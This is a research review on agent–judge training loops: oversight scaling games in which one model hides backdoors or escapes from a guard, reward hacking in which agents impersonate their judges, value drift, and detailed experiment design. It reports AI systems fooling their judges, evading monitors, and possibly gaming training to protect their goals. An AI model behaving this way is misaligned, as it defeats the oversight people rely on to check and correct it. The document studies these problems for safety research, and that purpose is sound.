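These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues relate them to general ability $g$, for which they use ratings from a public chatbot leaderboard. Over the middle of the range they model skill as a straight line with slope $m_G$ for Guards and $m_H$ for Houdinis, so that

$$E_H - E_G = \text{constant} + m_H\,g_H - m_G\,g_G.$$

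The gap in general ability determines the outcome by itself only if the agent's and judge's performance rise equally steeply with ability, and in these games they usually didn't. In debate, abler judges did better but abler debaters did not, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the judge's ability. In a game where the agent (the Houdini) hides a backdoor in a program and the judge (the Guard) tries to spot it, the Houdini's performance rose steeply with ability while the Guard's barely changed, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the agent's ability. However, abler Houdinis did better only because their backdoors were more likely to work, and Guards found the working ones no harder to spot.

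For a Houdini 400 points above the initial Guard in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight ranged from 9.4% in a simulated AI escape to 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. These estimates allow for a chain of intermediate overseers and assume that the straight-line trends continue. The Houdinis were following prompts and had not been trained against a Guard.

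In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an agent of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller, frozen Flash Lite model as the judge. The agent's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained commentary impersonating the judge or a critic. Adding a critic trained to argue against each solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer.

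Kenton and colleagues write that this kind of exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the agent. When they weakened the judge further by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, the agent exploited it sooner. But they used the same agent in both cases, so weakening the judge also widened the gap in ability between agent and judge. Either the wider gap or the weaker judge alone could explain the result. To separate these explanations, they would also have had to train a weaker agent against the weakened judge.

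Their experiment also shows that the gap can change sign during a run. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The agent started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge, so a gap measured before training would have the wrong sign for most of the run.

*FormalJudge* (2026) tests every pairing of agent and judge across four sizes of Qwen2.5 model, from 7B to 72B. The judges tried to detect deception in records of the agents' behaviour. They did worse as the agents grew, and smaller judges did worse than larger ones. However, these agents had not trained against the judges either.

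### Twelve pairings on school arithmetic

Wang designed the study of judge hacking to test the gap account against a *judge account*, in which the judge's own ability determines how fast and how far an agent exploits it. The study covers 12 of the 16 possible pairings of two agents (0.5B and 1.5B) with eight judges (0.6B to 8B, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families). Most pairings had four random seeds and a few had two. The whole project took about 67 hours of computing on A100 GPUs, so a small group could run a similar sweep.

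Wang measured the judge's ability by its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The answers came from the agent before training. The capability gap is then

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \log\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}},$$

where accuracy is the agent's share of correct answers at the start. A larger gap means that the judge is further ahead.

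Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept before training, so Wang tracked how much of the remaining room the agent had used up. With $\text{FPR}_0$ for the false-positive rate before training, the *fooled fraction* is

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}.$$

The 3B Qwen judge, for example, went from accepting 26.5% of the smaller agent's wrong answers to accepting about 86%, a fooled fraction of 0.81.

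Before training any agent against that 3B judge, Wang specified two comparisons, each between two agent–judge pairings. In each comparison, the gap account predicts that the agent facing the larger gap will take at least as long to fool its judge.

| Agent and judge | Gap | Steps until $h$ reached 0.5 | $h$ in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B agent, 3B judge | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B agent, 7B judge | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
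| 0.5B agent, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B agent, 3B judge | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

The opposite happened in both pairs. In the first, the agent with the larger gap fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the 7B judge's fooled fraction levelled off just below 0.5, so some runs took very long to reach the threshold or never did. With a threshold of 0.3, the agent still fooled its judge 2.6 times sooner.

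These comparisons count against the gap account, but they don't show that the judge is responsible, because the quicker run in each pair had the smaller agent as well as the weaker judge. The part of the grid where both agents faced the same judges is more useful for separating the two effects. It gives the average number of steps until $h$ reached 0.3.

| Judge | 0.5B agent | 1.5B agent |
|---|---|---|
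| Qwen 1.5B | 14 | 17 |
| Llama 3B | 19 | 34 |
| Qwen 3B | 17 | 23 |
| Qwen 7B | 49 | 45 |

With either agent, the 7B judge lasted much longer than the others. The larger agent was slower against three of the four judges, although the gap account predicts it should be faster. The difference between agents exceeded the noise for the 3B Qwen judge but not for the 7B one.

Over all 12 pairings, the late fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so the fraction tended to be lower for more accurate judges. Its correlation with the gap was −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34). The interval for the difference between these two correlations reaches zero, so the data don't establish that judge AUC is the better predictor. Neither judge AUC nor the gap had a correlation with the number of steps that was distinguishable from zero.

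The problem lies in the design as much as in the number of runs. The gap is a function of the AUC minus a constant for each agent, so the gap and the AUC rank the judges identically for any one agent. Since there were only two agents, adding a third and fourth of quite different ability would probably help more than adding another eight judges.

The study also provides little evidence about the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the agent is clearly abler than its judge. One pairing had a 0.6B judge and a 1.5B agent, but the judge solved 58.5% of the test problems, close to the agent's 61%. The agent fooled this judge and the 1.5B Qwen judge about equally fast. Judges of similar size can also perform differently. Among judges of 7B to 8B, the late fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. A sweep should put measured ability on its axes, with size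 as a label.

### Sharper sampling that looks like learning

In 11 of the 12 pairings, the agent's accuracy on its training problems rose early in the run. The 1.5B agent with the 3B Qwen judge went from 51% to 74%. It seems to have learned some mathematics from the judge before exploitation became dominant.

Wang checked this by testing the agents with both random sampling and *greedy* decoding. During training, an agent samples its words at random, so it sometimes gives an answer other than the one it favours. In greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable next word. An agent that favours the right answer to a problem but samples it only half the time can reach 90% sampled accuracy on that problem just by becoming more consistent, while its greedy accuracy stays the same.

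Sharper sampling explained most of the gain in sampled accuracy. After 50 steps, the 1.5B agent's sampled accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 23 points and its greedy accuracy by 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Against the same judge, the 0.5B agent gained 13 points in sampled accuracy and 0.4 points in greedy accuracy. Two other pairings showed the same pattern.

A control with a *gold reward*, given only for correct answers, helps distinguish an effect of the judge from a training method that could not have taught the agent anything. After 150 steps, training with the gold reward had raised the larger agent's greedy accuracy by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so that agent's lack of progress under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller agent gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its flat accuracy under a judge may reflect training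 that was too short or too weak for a model of that size.

Sharpening can also look like value drift. Suppose an agent picks the coin toss 60% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. If training makes the agent more consistent, these rates might become 90% and 0%, raising the average to 45%, even though the agent still prefers the same option on every prompt. The change in behaviour is real, but it can happen without a judge that favours gambles. If larger agents sharpen faster, a sweep would also show "drift" increasing with size. Recording the most likely choice on each prompt alongside the sampled rate would reveal this.

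### Larger agents against one judge

Wang's agents were very small. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained agents of 7B, 14B and 32B parameters on medical questions, all with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that three stronger models unanimously rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

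Changing the judge made far more difference. When the 7B agent trained against the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not climb. This fits the judge account. So does Gao and colleagues' finding that a 6B agent over-optimized about as much as a 1.2B one. Neither result rules out that agents above some larger size could find a kind of flaw that smaller ones never find.

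A better judge may also only delay exploitation. Liu and colleagues paired each of four judges, ranging from 1.7B to 14B parameters, with each of three agents. The judges gave scores without reasoning first. Larger judges raised the gold score's peak and delayed its fall, but every agent was exploiting its judge by the end.

### When the more accurate judge trains the worse agent

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) complicates the evidence so far, which favours judges that are good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The task was creative writing, with Qwen3 agents of 0.6B to 8B parameters and judges of 0.6B to 14B. The agents learned by DPO on fresh pairs of their own stories. The gold evaluator was a 32B model trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with readers' votes 79% of the time on held-out stories.

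One kind of judge gave its verdict at once, and the other reasoned first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often in comparisons of a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, agents trained with the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak gold rating. The average difference in peak rating was 126 Elo points, and five of the eight differences exceeded the uncertainty in the ratings. Higher accuracy also didn't always produce a better agent within a single judge's training, where a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better agent than a later version with 82.3%.

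This need not contradict Wang's result, because Wang tested each judge on answers by the agent it was about to train, whereas Raychev and colleagues tested theirs on stories by people. A judge can be accurate on human stories and unreliable on what an agent writes after 300 steps of training against that judge. Wang's judges were also ordinary chat models with no special training as judges, and accuracy gained by such training may not hold up as well when an agent is trained against the judge. *Exposure*, which takes into account what the agent writes, may be a better guide than accuracy on any fixed set.

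The ranking depends on the gold evaluator, which also answers immediately and comes from the same model family. When a different, larger Qwen model compared stories from the best versions of the agents, it preferred stories by agents trained with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to be conclusive. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated agent's stories opened with the same line, which few readers would consider good writing.

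The design also limits what the results can show about gaps between agent and judge size. Raychev and colleagues varied the judge's size only with a 4B agent, and the agent's size only with a 4B judge. A fitted formula that adds a gain for each doubling of the agent to a gain for each doubling of the judge explains 95% of the variation in their results. But no run paired, for example, an 8B agent with a 14B judge, so the experiments don't test whether the two gains add up when both sizes change. The formula also has six coefficients fitted to 16 results, each from a single training run.

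One result does point toward the gap account. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B agent's gold rating peaked around step 130 and the 4B agent's around step 320. The larger agent may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner. With the judge that answered immediately, the 8B agent kept improving until about step 450, so the early peak may depend on the kind of judge.

### Predicting the next size

A sweep is best suited to interpolation. With results for 1B and 4B agents, an estimate for a 2B agent is fairly safe, provided the judge's size is also within the tested range. Estimates outside that range require an assumption about how results change with size.

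Suppose an experimenter measures how many points an agent's gambling rate rises over ten rounds, at four sizes from 0.5B to 4B. If $x$ is the number of doublings from 1B, the line $20 - 3x$ and the curve $20 - 3.3x + 0.4x^2$ fit the results almost equally well.

| Agent | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23 | 24 |
| 1B | 20 | 20 |
| 2B | 17 | 17 |
| 4B | 14 | 15 |
| 8B | 11 | 14 |
| 16B | 8 | 13 |
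| 64B | 2 | 15 |

Up to 4B, the two never differ by more than one point. At 64B, one indicates that drift has almost vanished, while the other indicates that it is as strong as at 4B and rising.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that models get worse at some tasks as they grow, and that at others they get worse and then recover. Engels and colleagues expect two flat stretches in their games, one where a model is too weak to play at all and one where more ability no longer helps. A sweep entirely within a flat stretch would suggest that size makes no difference.

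Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed attempts to predict large models' performance on particular tasks from smaller models' training losses. The results lay close to a straight line in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with regular trends even among models with a few million parameters if researchers tune each one carefully, but it recommends caution in extrapolating those trends. An agent–judge sweep therefore needs the learning rate tuned at every size, since a badly tuned small model can bend the curve by itself.

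A fitted trend should therefore come with an interval. If each of the four measurements in the example has a standard error of 3 points, the straight line predicts a rise of 11 points for a new 8B agent, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 20. For 64B, the interval runs from −14 to 18, which is too wide to be useful. These intervals also assume that the trend is a straight line. With nine times as many runs at each size, the standard error falls to 1 point and the interval for 8B narrows to 8 to 14, which still just includes the curve's value. At 16B, the interval would be 4 to 12 and would exclude the curve's value of 13, so 16B is the smallest agent size at which the experiment could tell the two rules apart.

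As with the forecasts from spread and agreement, the experimenter should record this prediction before training the larger agent. Wang's study shows why. After eight pairings, Wang compared several measurements taken before training to see which best matched the late fooled fraction. The best match was a measure of how sharply an answer's chance of being correct rose with the judge's score, which had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the prediction formula and trained the 0.5B agent against three new judges. For these judges, AUC predicted better, with an average error of 0.095 compared with 0.188 for the other measure.

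The winning candidate probably looked better than it was, because it was chosen from several on the basis of only eight results. But three new judges are too few to justify choosing AUC instead. AUC ranked all three correctly, which a random ranking would do one time in six. With five new judges, a random ranking would be entirely correct only one time in 120.

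## One experiment worked through in numbers

The design below is an invented example that combines the elements described so far. It measures how far a small, known preference in a judge moves an agent over twelve rounds, and whether the effect depends on the size of either model.

### The grid

The agents have 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The judges come in the same three sizes but from another developer, because copies of one model can pass preferences to each other through text that shows no sign of them. Every prompt offers a choice between a sure sum and a coin toss. A pilot sets the prizes so that each agent starts by gambling about half the time, which leaves room for that rate to rise or fall.

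In each round the agent writes six answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A frozen judge marks them out of ten, and SFT on the best two updates the agent, whose weights carry over. The planted bias is a bonus for answers that choose the toss: nothing, a quarter of a mark or a full mark. (The mark has to be an average, weighted by the probability the judge gives each whole number. With whole-number marks, a quarter of a mark would only break ties.)

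The experiment runs every combination of three agents, three judges, three doses and three random seeds. That makes 81 runs of twelve rounds each, or 972 rounds. Another 27 runs are controls. Nine keep answers at random, nine reverse the full-mark bonus, and nine restart from the original agent every round. The reversed-bonus and restarted runs use only the 3-billion-parameter judge.

The breeder's equation gives a forecast for each dose. Suppose that marks within a pool have a standard deviation of 1.5 before the bonus, that the spread $\sigma$ starts at 0.30, and that gambling has nothing to do with quality. A bonus of $\alpha$ marks then produces an agreement of

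$$\rho = \frac{\alpha\sigma}{\sqrt{1.5^2 + \alpha^2\sigma^2}},$$

and the gambling rate rises by $0.95\,\rho\,\sigma$ per round. The table gives the forecast share of gambles in percent, with the spread recalculated each round.

| Bonus | Agreement at the start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.25 marks | 0.05 | 51 | 54 | 67 |
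| 1 mark | 0.20 | 56 | 66 | 95 |

A three-round version of this experiment would probably miss the effect of the smaller bonus.

### What 81 runs can detect

A program can record which option the agent chose, so measuring the gambling rate requires no human raters. After every round, the agent answers 200 held-out dilemmas four times each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which four answers per question instead of one halve the variance of the average score, while unlimited answers would reduce it by only two thirds. Beyond four answers per dilemma, adding new dilemmas reduces the variance more than adding answers does.

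The dilemmas should all be different, not rewordings of a few. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each question in six wordings, and the correlation among them raised the variance of a comparison by a factor of up to three.

With 200 dilemmas, the test adds an error of about 2 points to each run's rate. Random variation in training probably matters more. If it makes runs of the same condition differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, the combined standard deviation is about 5.5 points. The smallest differences the grid would then detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, are as follows.

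| Comparison | Runs | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full-mark bonus against none, over all pairings | 27 against 27 | 4 points |
| Effect of the bonus in the largest agent against the smallest | Four groups of 9 | 11 points |
| Full-mark bonus against none, in one pairing of agent and judge | 3 against 3 | 17 points |

The grid therefore gives good estimates of averages but poor estimates of individual cells. If the 7-billion-parameter agent looked unusually resistant to the smallest judge, three seeds would rarely be enough to confirm it.

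Kaplan found that scores for one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, so models under comparison should be tested on the same server, with the starting agent retested alongside them.

The other finding concerns agents that can reason before they answer. Kaplan fine-tuned such a model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it would turn down resources and influence it didn't need. With reasoning on, it turned them down about as often as a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it turned them down 30 points less often. If the agents can reason, the experimenter should test them with reasoning on and off.

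### How many answers people need to rate

Whether the advice is good, and whether it pushes the reader toward risk, are questions for human raters. To detect a change of $\delta$ in a rate near $p$, each condition needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

independent answers, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. From a starting rate of 50%, a 10-point change requires about 390 answers per condition and a 5-point change about 1,570.

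The main grid has 27 combinations of agent, judge and dose. Rating 390 answers per combination in each of the twelve rounds makes 126,360 answers. With two raters per answer, three minutes per rating and pay of $20 an hour, the ratings would take about 12,600 hours and cost about $253,000. Aiming for 5 points instead of 10 would raise the cost to about $1 million.

Even this assumes that the answers are independent, and answers from the same run are not. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, the *design effect*, which is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance:

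$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,\rho_{\text{run}},$$

with $m$ for the number of answers per run and $\rho_{\text{run}}$ for the correlation between answers from one run. If runs differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, this correlation is $0.05^2/0.25 = 0.01$, which sounds negligible. But with 130 answers from each of three runs, the design effect is 2.29, so 390 answers carry only as much information as 170 independent ones. More ratings can't fix this, because with three runs the equivalent number never exceeds 300 however many answers people read. Only more runs help.

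A better plan is to rate only the runs that combine the smallest or largest agent, the smallest or largest judge, and either the full-mark bonus or no bonus. Averaging over the four agent–judge pairings leaves 12 runs for each dose. Rating 60 last-round answers from each run, 1,440 in all, is enough to detect a difference of just under 10 points between the doses.

The first round needs only 200 rated answers from each of the two starting agents, because all runs with the same agent size begin from the same model. That brings the total to 1,840 answers, 3,680 ratings and about $3,700. A gold evaluator marks the test answers from every cell and round, and the human ratings correct its marks at the corners. If the correction differs a lot between corners, the evaluator's marks for the cells in between are less reliable.

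*GYROval* also warns that the usual methods for correlated data need around 50 independent groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8–12%. Twenty-four runs are not many more, so it is safer to average the data within each run and compare those averages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points to evidence for Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of averages to have different variances.

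Normal-approximation error bars for a single run are also unreliable at this size. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points. If raters approve all 60 answers from a run, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although a true approval rate of 95% could also produce that result.

### What to fix before the first run

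Wang's documentation is a good model. Each of the study's seven stages had a written specification, and Wang recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the file before the runs, which would expose any later edit. Wang also listed what changed afterwards. In the first stage, for example, some agents stopped using the required answer format, so the scoring program counted correct answers as wrong. Wang replaced the scoring rule and re-scored all eight runs.

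For the gambling experiment, the primary measure is the average gambling rate over rounds 10 to 12, in runs with the full-mark bonus minus runs with none. The experimenter would record four predictions:

1. The difference is 43 points for the full-mark bonus and 15 for the quarter-mark bonus. An average more than 10 points away from either figure counts against the forecast.
2. Reversing the full-mark bonus lowers gambling by about as much as the bonus raises it.
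3. Runs that keep answers at random stay, on average, within 5 points of where they started.
4. Agent size matters only through spread and agreement. If the largest and smallest agents still differ by 11 points or more after the forecast allows for both, the prediction fails.

The 43 and 15 depend on the assumed spread and marks. The experimenter can get the real figures before any training by sampling and marking the first pool of answers. Lyu and colleagues recorded a prediction along with the window of training steps in which they expected exploitation to begin. In all nine runs where they had named the right flaw, exploitation began inside that window.

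The baseline is the run without a bonus, because training can change an agent even when the data contains nothing harmful. In Kaplan's experiments, fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered one model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points and another's, with reasoning off, by 31.

Five other values, including stated confidence and sycophancy, form a secondary panel. Holm's method limits false alarms among them by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. A mixed model, as described in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), can estimate the effects of agent, judge and dose together.

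*Stopping rule.* Every run lasts twelve rounds, and only a spending cap can end the experiment early. Testing after each of the three seeds and stopping at the first significant result would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 11%. Wang had a cap of 24 GPU-hours for the second stage and dropped a planned seed because of it. Completing the grid for one seed before starting the next keeps the comparison balanced if the experiment reaches the cap.

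To check for lost ability, the experimenter also has the agent calculate the expected value of several bets and answer 200 open factual questions after each round. The agent counts as having drifted toward risk only if it gambles more on bad, even and good bets alike. A run counts as collapsed if its coherence score falls below 70 out of 100 in two consecutive rounds. Collapsed runs still continue to round 12, and the experimenter reports the primary measure with and without them.

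The test records both the agent's sampled choices and its most likely choice on each dilemma, to distinguish drift from the agent picking the same favored choice more often. All sampled answers should use the same temperature, which sets how random the choice of words is. Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one example from Miller, setting it to zero raises an unchanged model's average score from 67% to 75%.

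### Compute and cost

Lyu and colleagues' main runs took 4.8 hours on average on one RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor. In each run, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent produced 76,800 answers, and the judge was usually about as large as the agent. A run in the gambling experiment produces 72,000 answers, so it should take about 4.5 hours with the same pairing. If time grows in proportion to the combined size of the two models, a gambling run takes about 1.5 hours per billion parameters.

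| Part | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Main grid | 81 | 932 |
| Answers kept at random (no judge) | 9 | 52 |
| Reversed bonus | 9 | 92 |
| Restart every round | 9 | 92 |
| Tests, gold evaluator, pilots and failures (50% extra) | – | 584 |
| Total | 108 | 1,752 |

The estimate is probably high for the training, because SFT on a third of the answers takes less computation than GRPO on all of them, and advice about a coin toss is shorter than a solution to a math problem. It also assumes that the largest agent fits on one processor, which requires LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. However, Wang's software and older A100 processors needed more than twice as long per answer for an agent of the same size. At that rate, the total would be about 4,000 hours.

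Prices vary nearly as much. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour for the widely used H100. If an H100 is at least as fast as Lyu and colleagues' processor, 1,752 hours would be enough, at a cost of about $4,800 at the $2.74 transaction price or $6,200 at the advertised one. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for the group of processors that includes the A100 and the H100, so 4,000 hours on A100s would cost about $6,400. H100 rents were rising again in late November, according to *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

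With the lowest of these figures, computing and ratings together cost about $8,500, excluding the researchers' time. Rating every cell would have cost about fifty times as much as the computing.

### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | Pattern in the data | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | Gambling differs by less than 5 points between doses | A bonus of this size barely moves this value in twelve rounds | That other values, stronger biases or longer loops are safe |
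| Drift toward the planted bias | Gambling rises with the dose and falls when the bonus is reversed | The judge's preference caused the change, and the forecast was or wasn't accurate | That an ordinary judge's own biases act the same way, or that much larger agents would respond alike |
| Drift elsewhere | Another value on the panel moves, such as confidence | The loop changes more than the planted preference | Which feature of the answers or the judge is responsible |
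| Collapse | Coherence or arithmetic fails and choices approach guesswork | The loop is unstable at these settings | What the agent would have valued had it stayed coherent |

To report "no drift", the experimenter needs more than a non-significant result. Kaplan's rule is to state the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. In the main comparison, that interval extends about 2.5 points either side of the estimate, so a measured difference of 2 points would support the statement that any effect is below 5 points. The same difference in a single pairing of agent and judge would not support that statement. The experimenter should also check that the answers the judge kept contained more gambles than the ones it discarded. If they didn't, the bonus put no pressure on the agent to change.

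Drift in other traits, such as confidence, has two possible explanations, which we can separate by comparing doses of the bonus. If confidence rises equally with and without the bonus, the cause is the judge's usual preferences or the training itself, and the runs that kept answers at random help show which. If confidence rises only with the bonus, the rise probably accompanies gambling in the agent's answers.

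The smallest agents in one grid might collapse while the largest drift toward the bias, so the experimenter should report the count of each outcome by agent size along with the average.

### On a tenth of the budget

An experimenter with about $850 should cut the sweep across sizes first, because it uses most of the compute and a smaller version would reveal little. They can also drop the reversed and restarted runs, and the full-mark bonus, which would almost certainly change the agent's behavior, so testing it would add little.

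This leaves one pairing, say the 1.5-billion-parameter agent with the 3-billion-parameter judge, trained with and without the quarter-mark bonus. Ten seeds for each condition make 20 runs, which take about 200 GPU-hours and cost $555. The forecast difference is 15 points. This experiment could detect a difference of about 7 points, whereas any single pairing in the full grid could detect only a difference of 17 or more. It would not show how model size affects the result.

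It is worth keeping all the seeds because results can vary between runs. When Roe and colleagues reran a setting in which sycophancy had grown, using the same seed model, it grew again in only 5 of 10 attempts. It is also worth keeping all the rounds, because the forecast difference after six rounds is only about 8 points, barely above what the experiment can detect.

About $290 would be left for human raters, enough for two ratings on each of roughly 145 answers. If these ratings were spread over 20 runs, they could detect a difference between the two conditions only if it were about 25 points or larger. It would be more useful to use them all to check the gold evaluator on last-round answers, where its mistakes are likely to be largest.

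## Why researchers disagree on whether the work is worth doing

Two researchers can accept every number from a small agent–judge experiment and still disagree about whether anyone should have run it. Usually they disagree about how the small loop relates to the much larger systems that people worry about. The case for the work rests on five premises:

1. Small and large loops change an agent's values by the same mechanism.
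2. The values that experimenters can measure stand in for the ones that matter.
3. Trends across model size continue, or researchers can see a break coming.
4. Planted biases and habits act like natural ones.
5. The result would change a decision, and would do so better than other research for the same effort.

Researchers who differ modestly on each of the five premises can differ widely on whether all of them hold. If the premises were independent, someone who gave each a 90% chance should give all five together 59%, while someone who gave each 70% should give all five 17%. The premises aren't really independent, though, and some uses of a small loop need only a few of them. For example, checking whether a monitor detects drift that the experimenter planted doesn't require trends to continue in larger models, although forecasting how a commercial system will behave does.

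### Whether small and large loops work the same way

The argument for a shared mechanism comes from the 2023 agenda on supervising AIs that improve AIs, which gives the example of a model whose bias grows as it filters its successors' data. Pope extends this to factual beliefs, political attitudes and writing style, and suggests it may explain why an early version of ChatGPT wrote poetry in only one style. The argument does not depend on the model's size.

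The same agenda also contains a good reason for doubt. Pope expects that future systems may know their outputs affect their training, and may use this to steer what they become. In the small loops, the agent does nothing to influence the judge's selection, but a more capable agent might.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) argues that long training on tasks like running a business may favour agents with long-term goals. Most such agents would have a reason to behave well in training so that their goals survive, and rewarding good outcomes would then put no pressure on those goals. The forecasting rule from *Value Dynamics* suggests how this might look in an agent–judge loop. Suppose an agent gambles on a third of the prompts but makes the same choice in all six answers to any given prompt. The spread within each prompt is then zero, so the rule predicts that the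 gambling rate will stay at 33% however strongly the judge dislikes gambling. An experiment with an ordinary small agent would have led researchers to expect the rate to fall.

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues thought a model would find it hard to resist training like this, because it would have to bias its own samples in just the right way. They also suggested studying abilities that current models lack by supplying the missing piece in the prompt. An experimenter could explain the loop to the agent, ask it to protect its taste for gambling, and see whether the spread shrinks. That would show whether the strategy works, but not whether an agent would think of it unprompted.

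Small loops also have a fixed ground truth. Hubinger worries most about overseeing systems whose work people can't check, and thinks current models haven't reached that point. An experimenter can imitate the problem by hiding the correct answers from the judge, as Wang and Zhou did, but the experimenter still has them. Such a loop can show what happens to an agent whose judge can't check its work, but not whether people in the judge's position would notice.

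The last important difference is that most agent–judge loops can't rewrite themselves. The agent's weights change, but its instructions, tools and selection rules stay as the experimenter wrote them.

### Loops that edit code

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) provide some evidence on self-editing loops in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*. Their agent, Claude Opus 5, improved a program over 15 sessions, each starting from the code saved in the last. They put one of four short values statements in its instructions and restored the original wording before every session. "Openness" favoured bold changes, "conservation" favoured proven methods, and the other two statements covered self-enhancement and concern for others. One control group had no values statement, and another had irrelevant text of similar length. Each condition had ten runs on each of six tasks.

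Neither the model's weights nor the scoring ever changed in this experiment, so it isn't an agent–judge loop, and any bearing on value drift is an inference. But the statements clearly influenced what the agents built. After adjustment for the task, a randomly chosen openness run outscored a randomly chosen conservation run about 79% of the time. On a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, every openness run beat every conservation run, and the two groups used different kinds of search algorithm. In a version of the game 2048, openness programs averaged 438 lines, compared with 208 for conservation programs.

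Programs written under different values started out similar and became less alike over the sessions. Since the model stayed the same, the differences accumulated in the code. An experiment that tested only the agent's weights would miss this kind of change. Researchers could measure it by deleting the value statement halfway through and checking whether the later programs still differ.

The effect also depended on how much the agents could decide. In the game 2048, the gap between the highest and lowest average scores was 1.81 standard deviations when agents could write the whole program, and 0.70 when they could only tune a fixed engine. A choice between $50 and a coin toss gives an agent far less freedom than either setup. If the pattern holds for agent–judge loops, small experiments with simple choices may underestimate how much values matter in open-ended work.

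In another test on the polygon problem, Liang and colleagues let the agents rewrite their own values. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores shrank from about 60,000 points to 20,000, as agents that started with openness values did worse and those that started with conservation values did better. An optimist could say that different starting values converge, so mistakes in the original wording matter less, while a pessimist could say that the agents abandoned what their designers wrote. Most of the revised statements became highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. Neither reading has much support yet, because similar scores don't prove similar values and nobody tested the revised statements on other tasks.

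### What a coin toss can stand for

A model's attitude to gambling is convenient to study, but the worrying questions are whether a model stays honest when nobody can check and whether it lets people correct it. A small experiment on gambling helps answer those questions only if the model's attitude to gambling drifts in the same way as its honesty and its willingness to be corrected.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that both fields relied on anecdotes, often lacked clear hypotheses and control conditions, and attributed human traits to their subjects too readily. It seems natural to infer that the same criticism applies to agent–judge loops. An agent that chooses the toss more often may have picked up a habit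 of phrasing, so the count of its choices isn't enough to show that it wants risk.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) warns against inferring good goals from good behaviour. Soares expects models to improve on various measures of alignment while the underlying difficulty remains, which would give developers a false sense of security. On this view, a model's good answers to moral questions are hardly evidence either way, because capable models answer questions well. Summerfield and colleagues warn against inferring bad goals from bad behaviour, and both objections apply to a value score.

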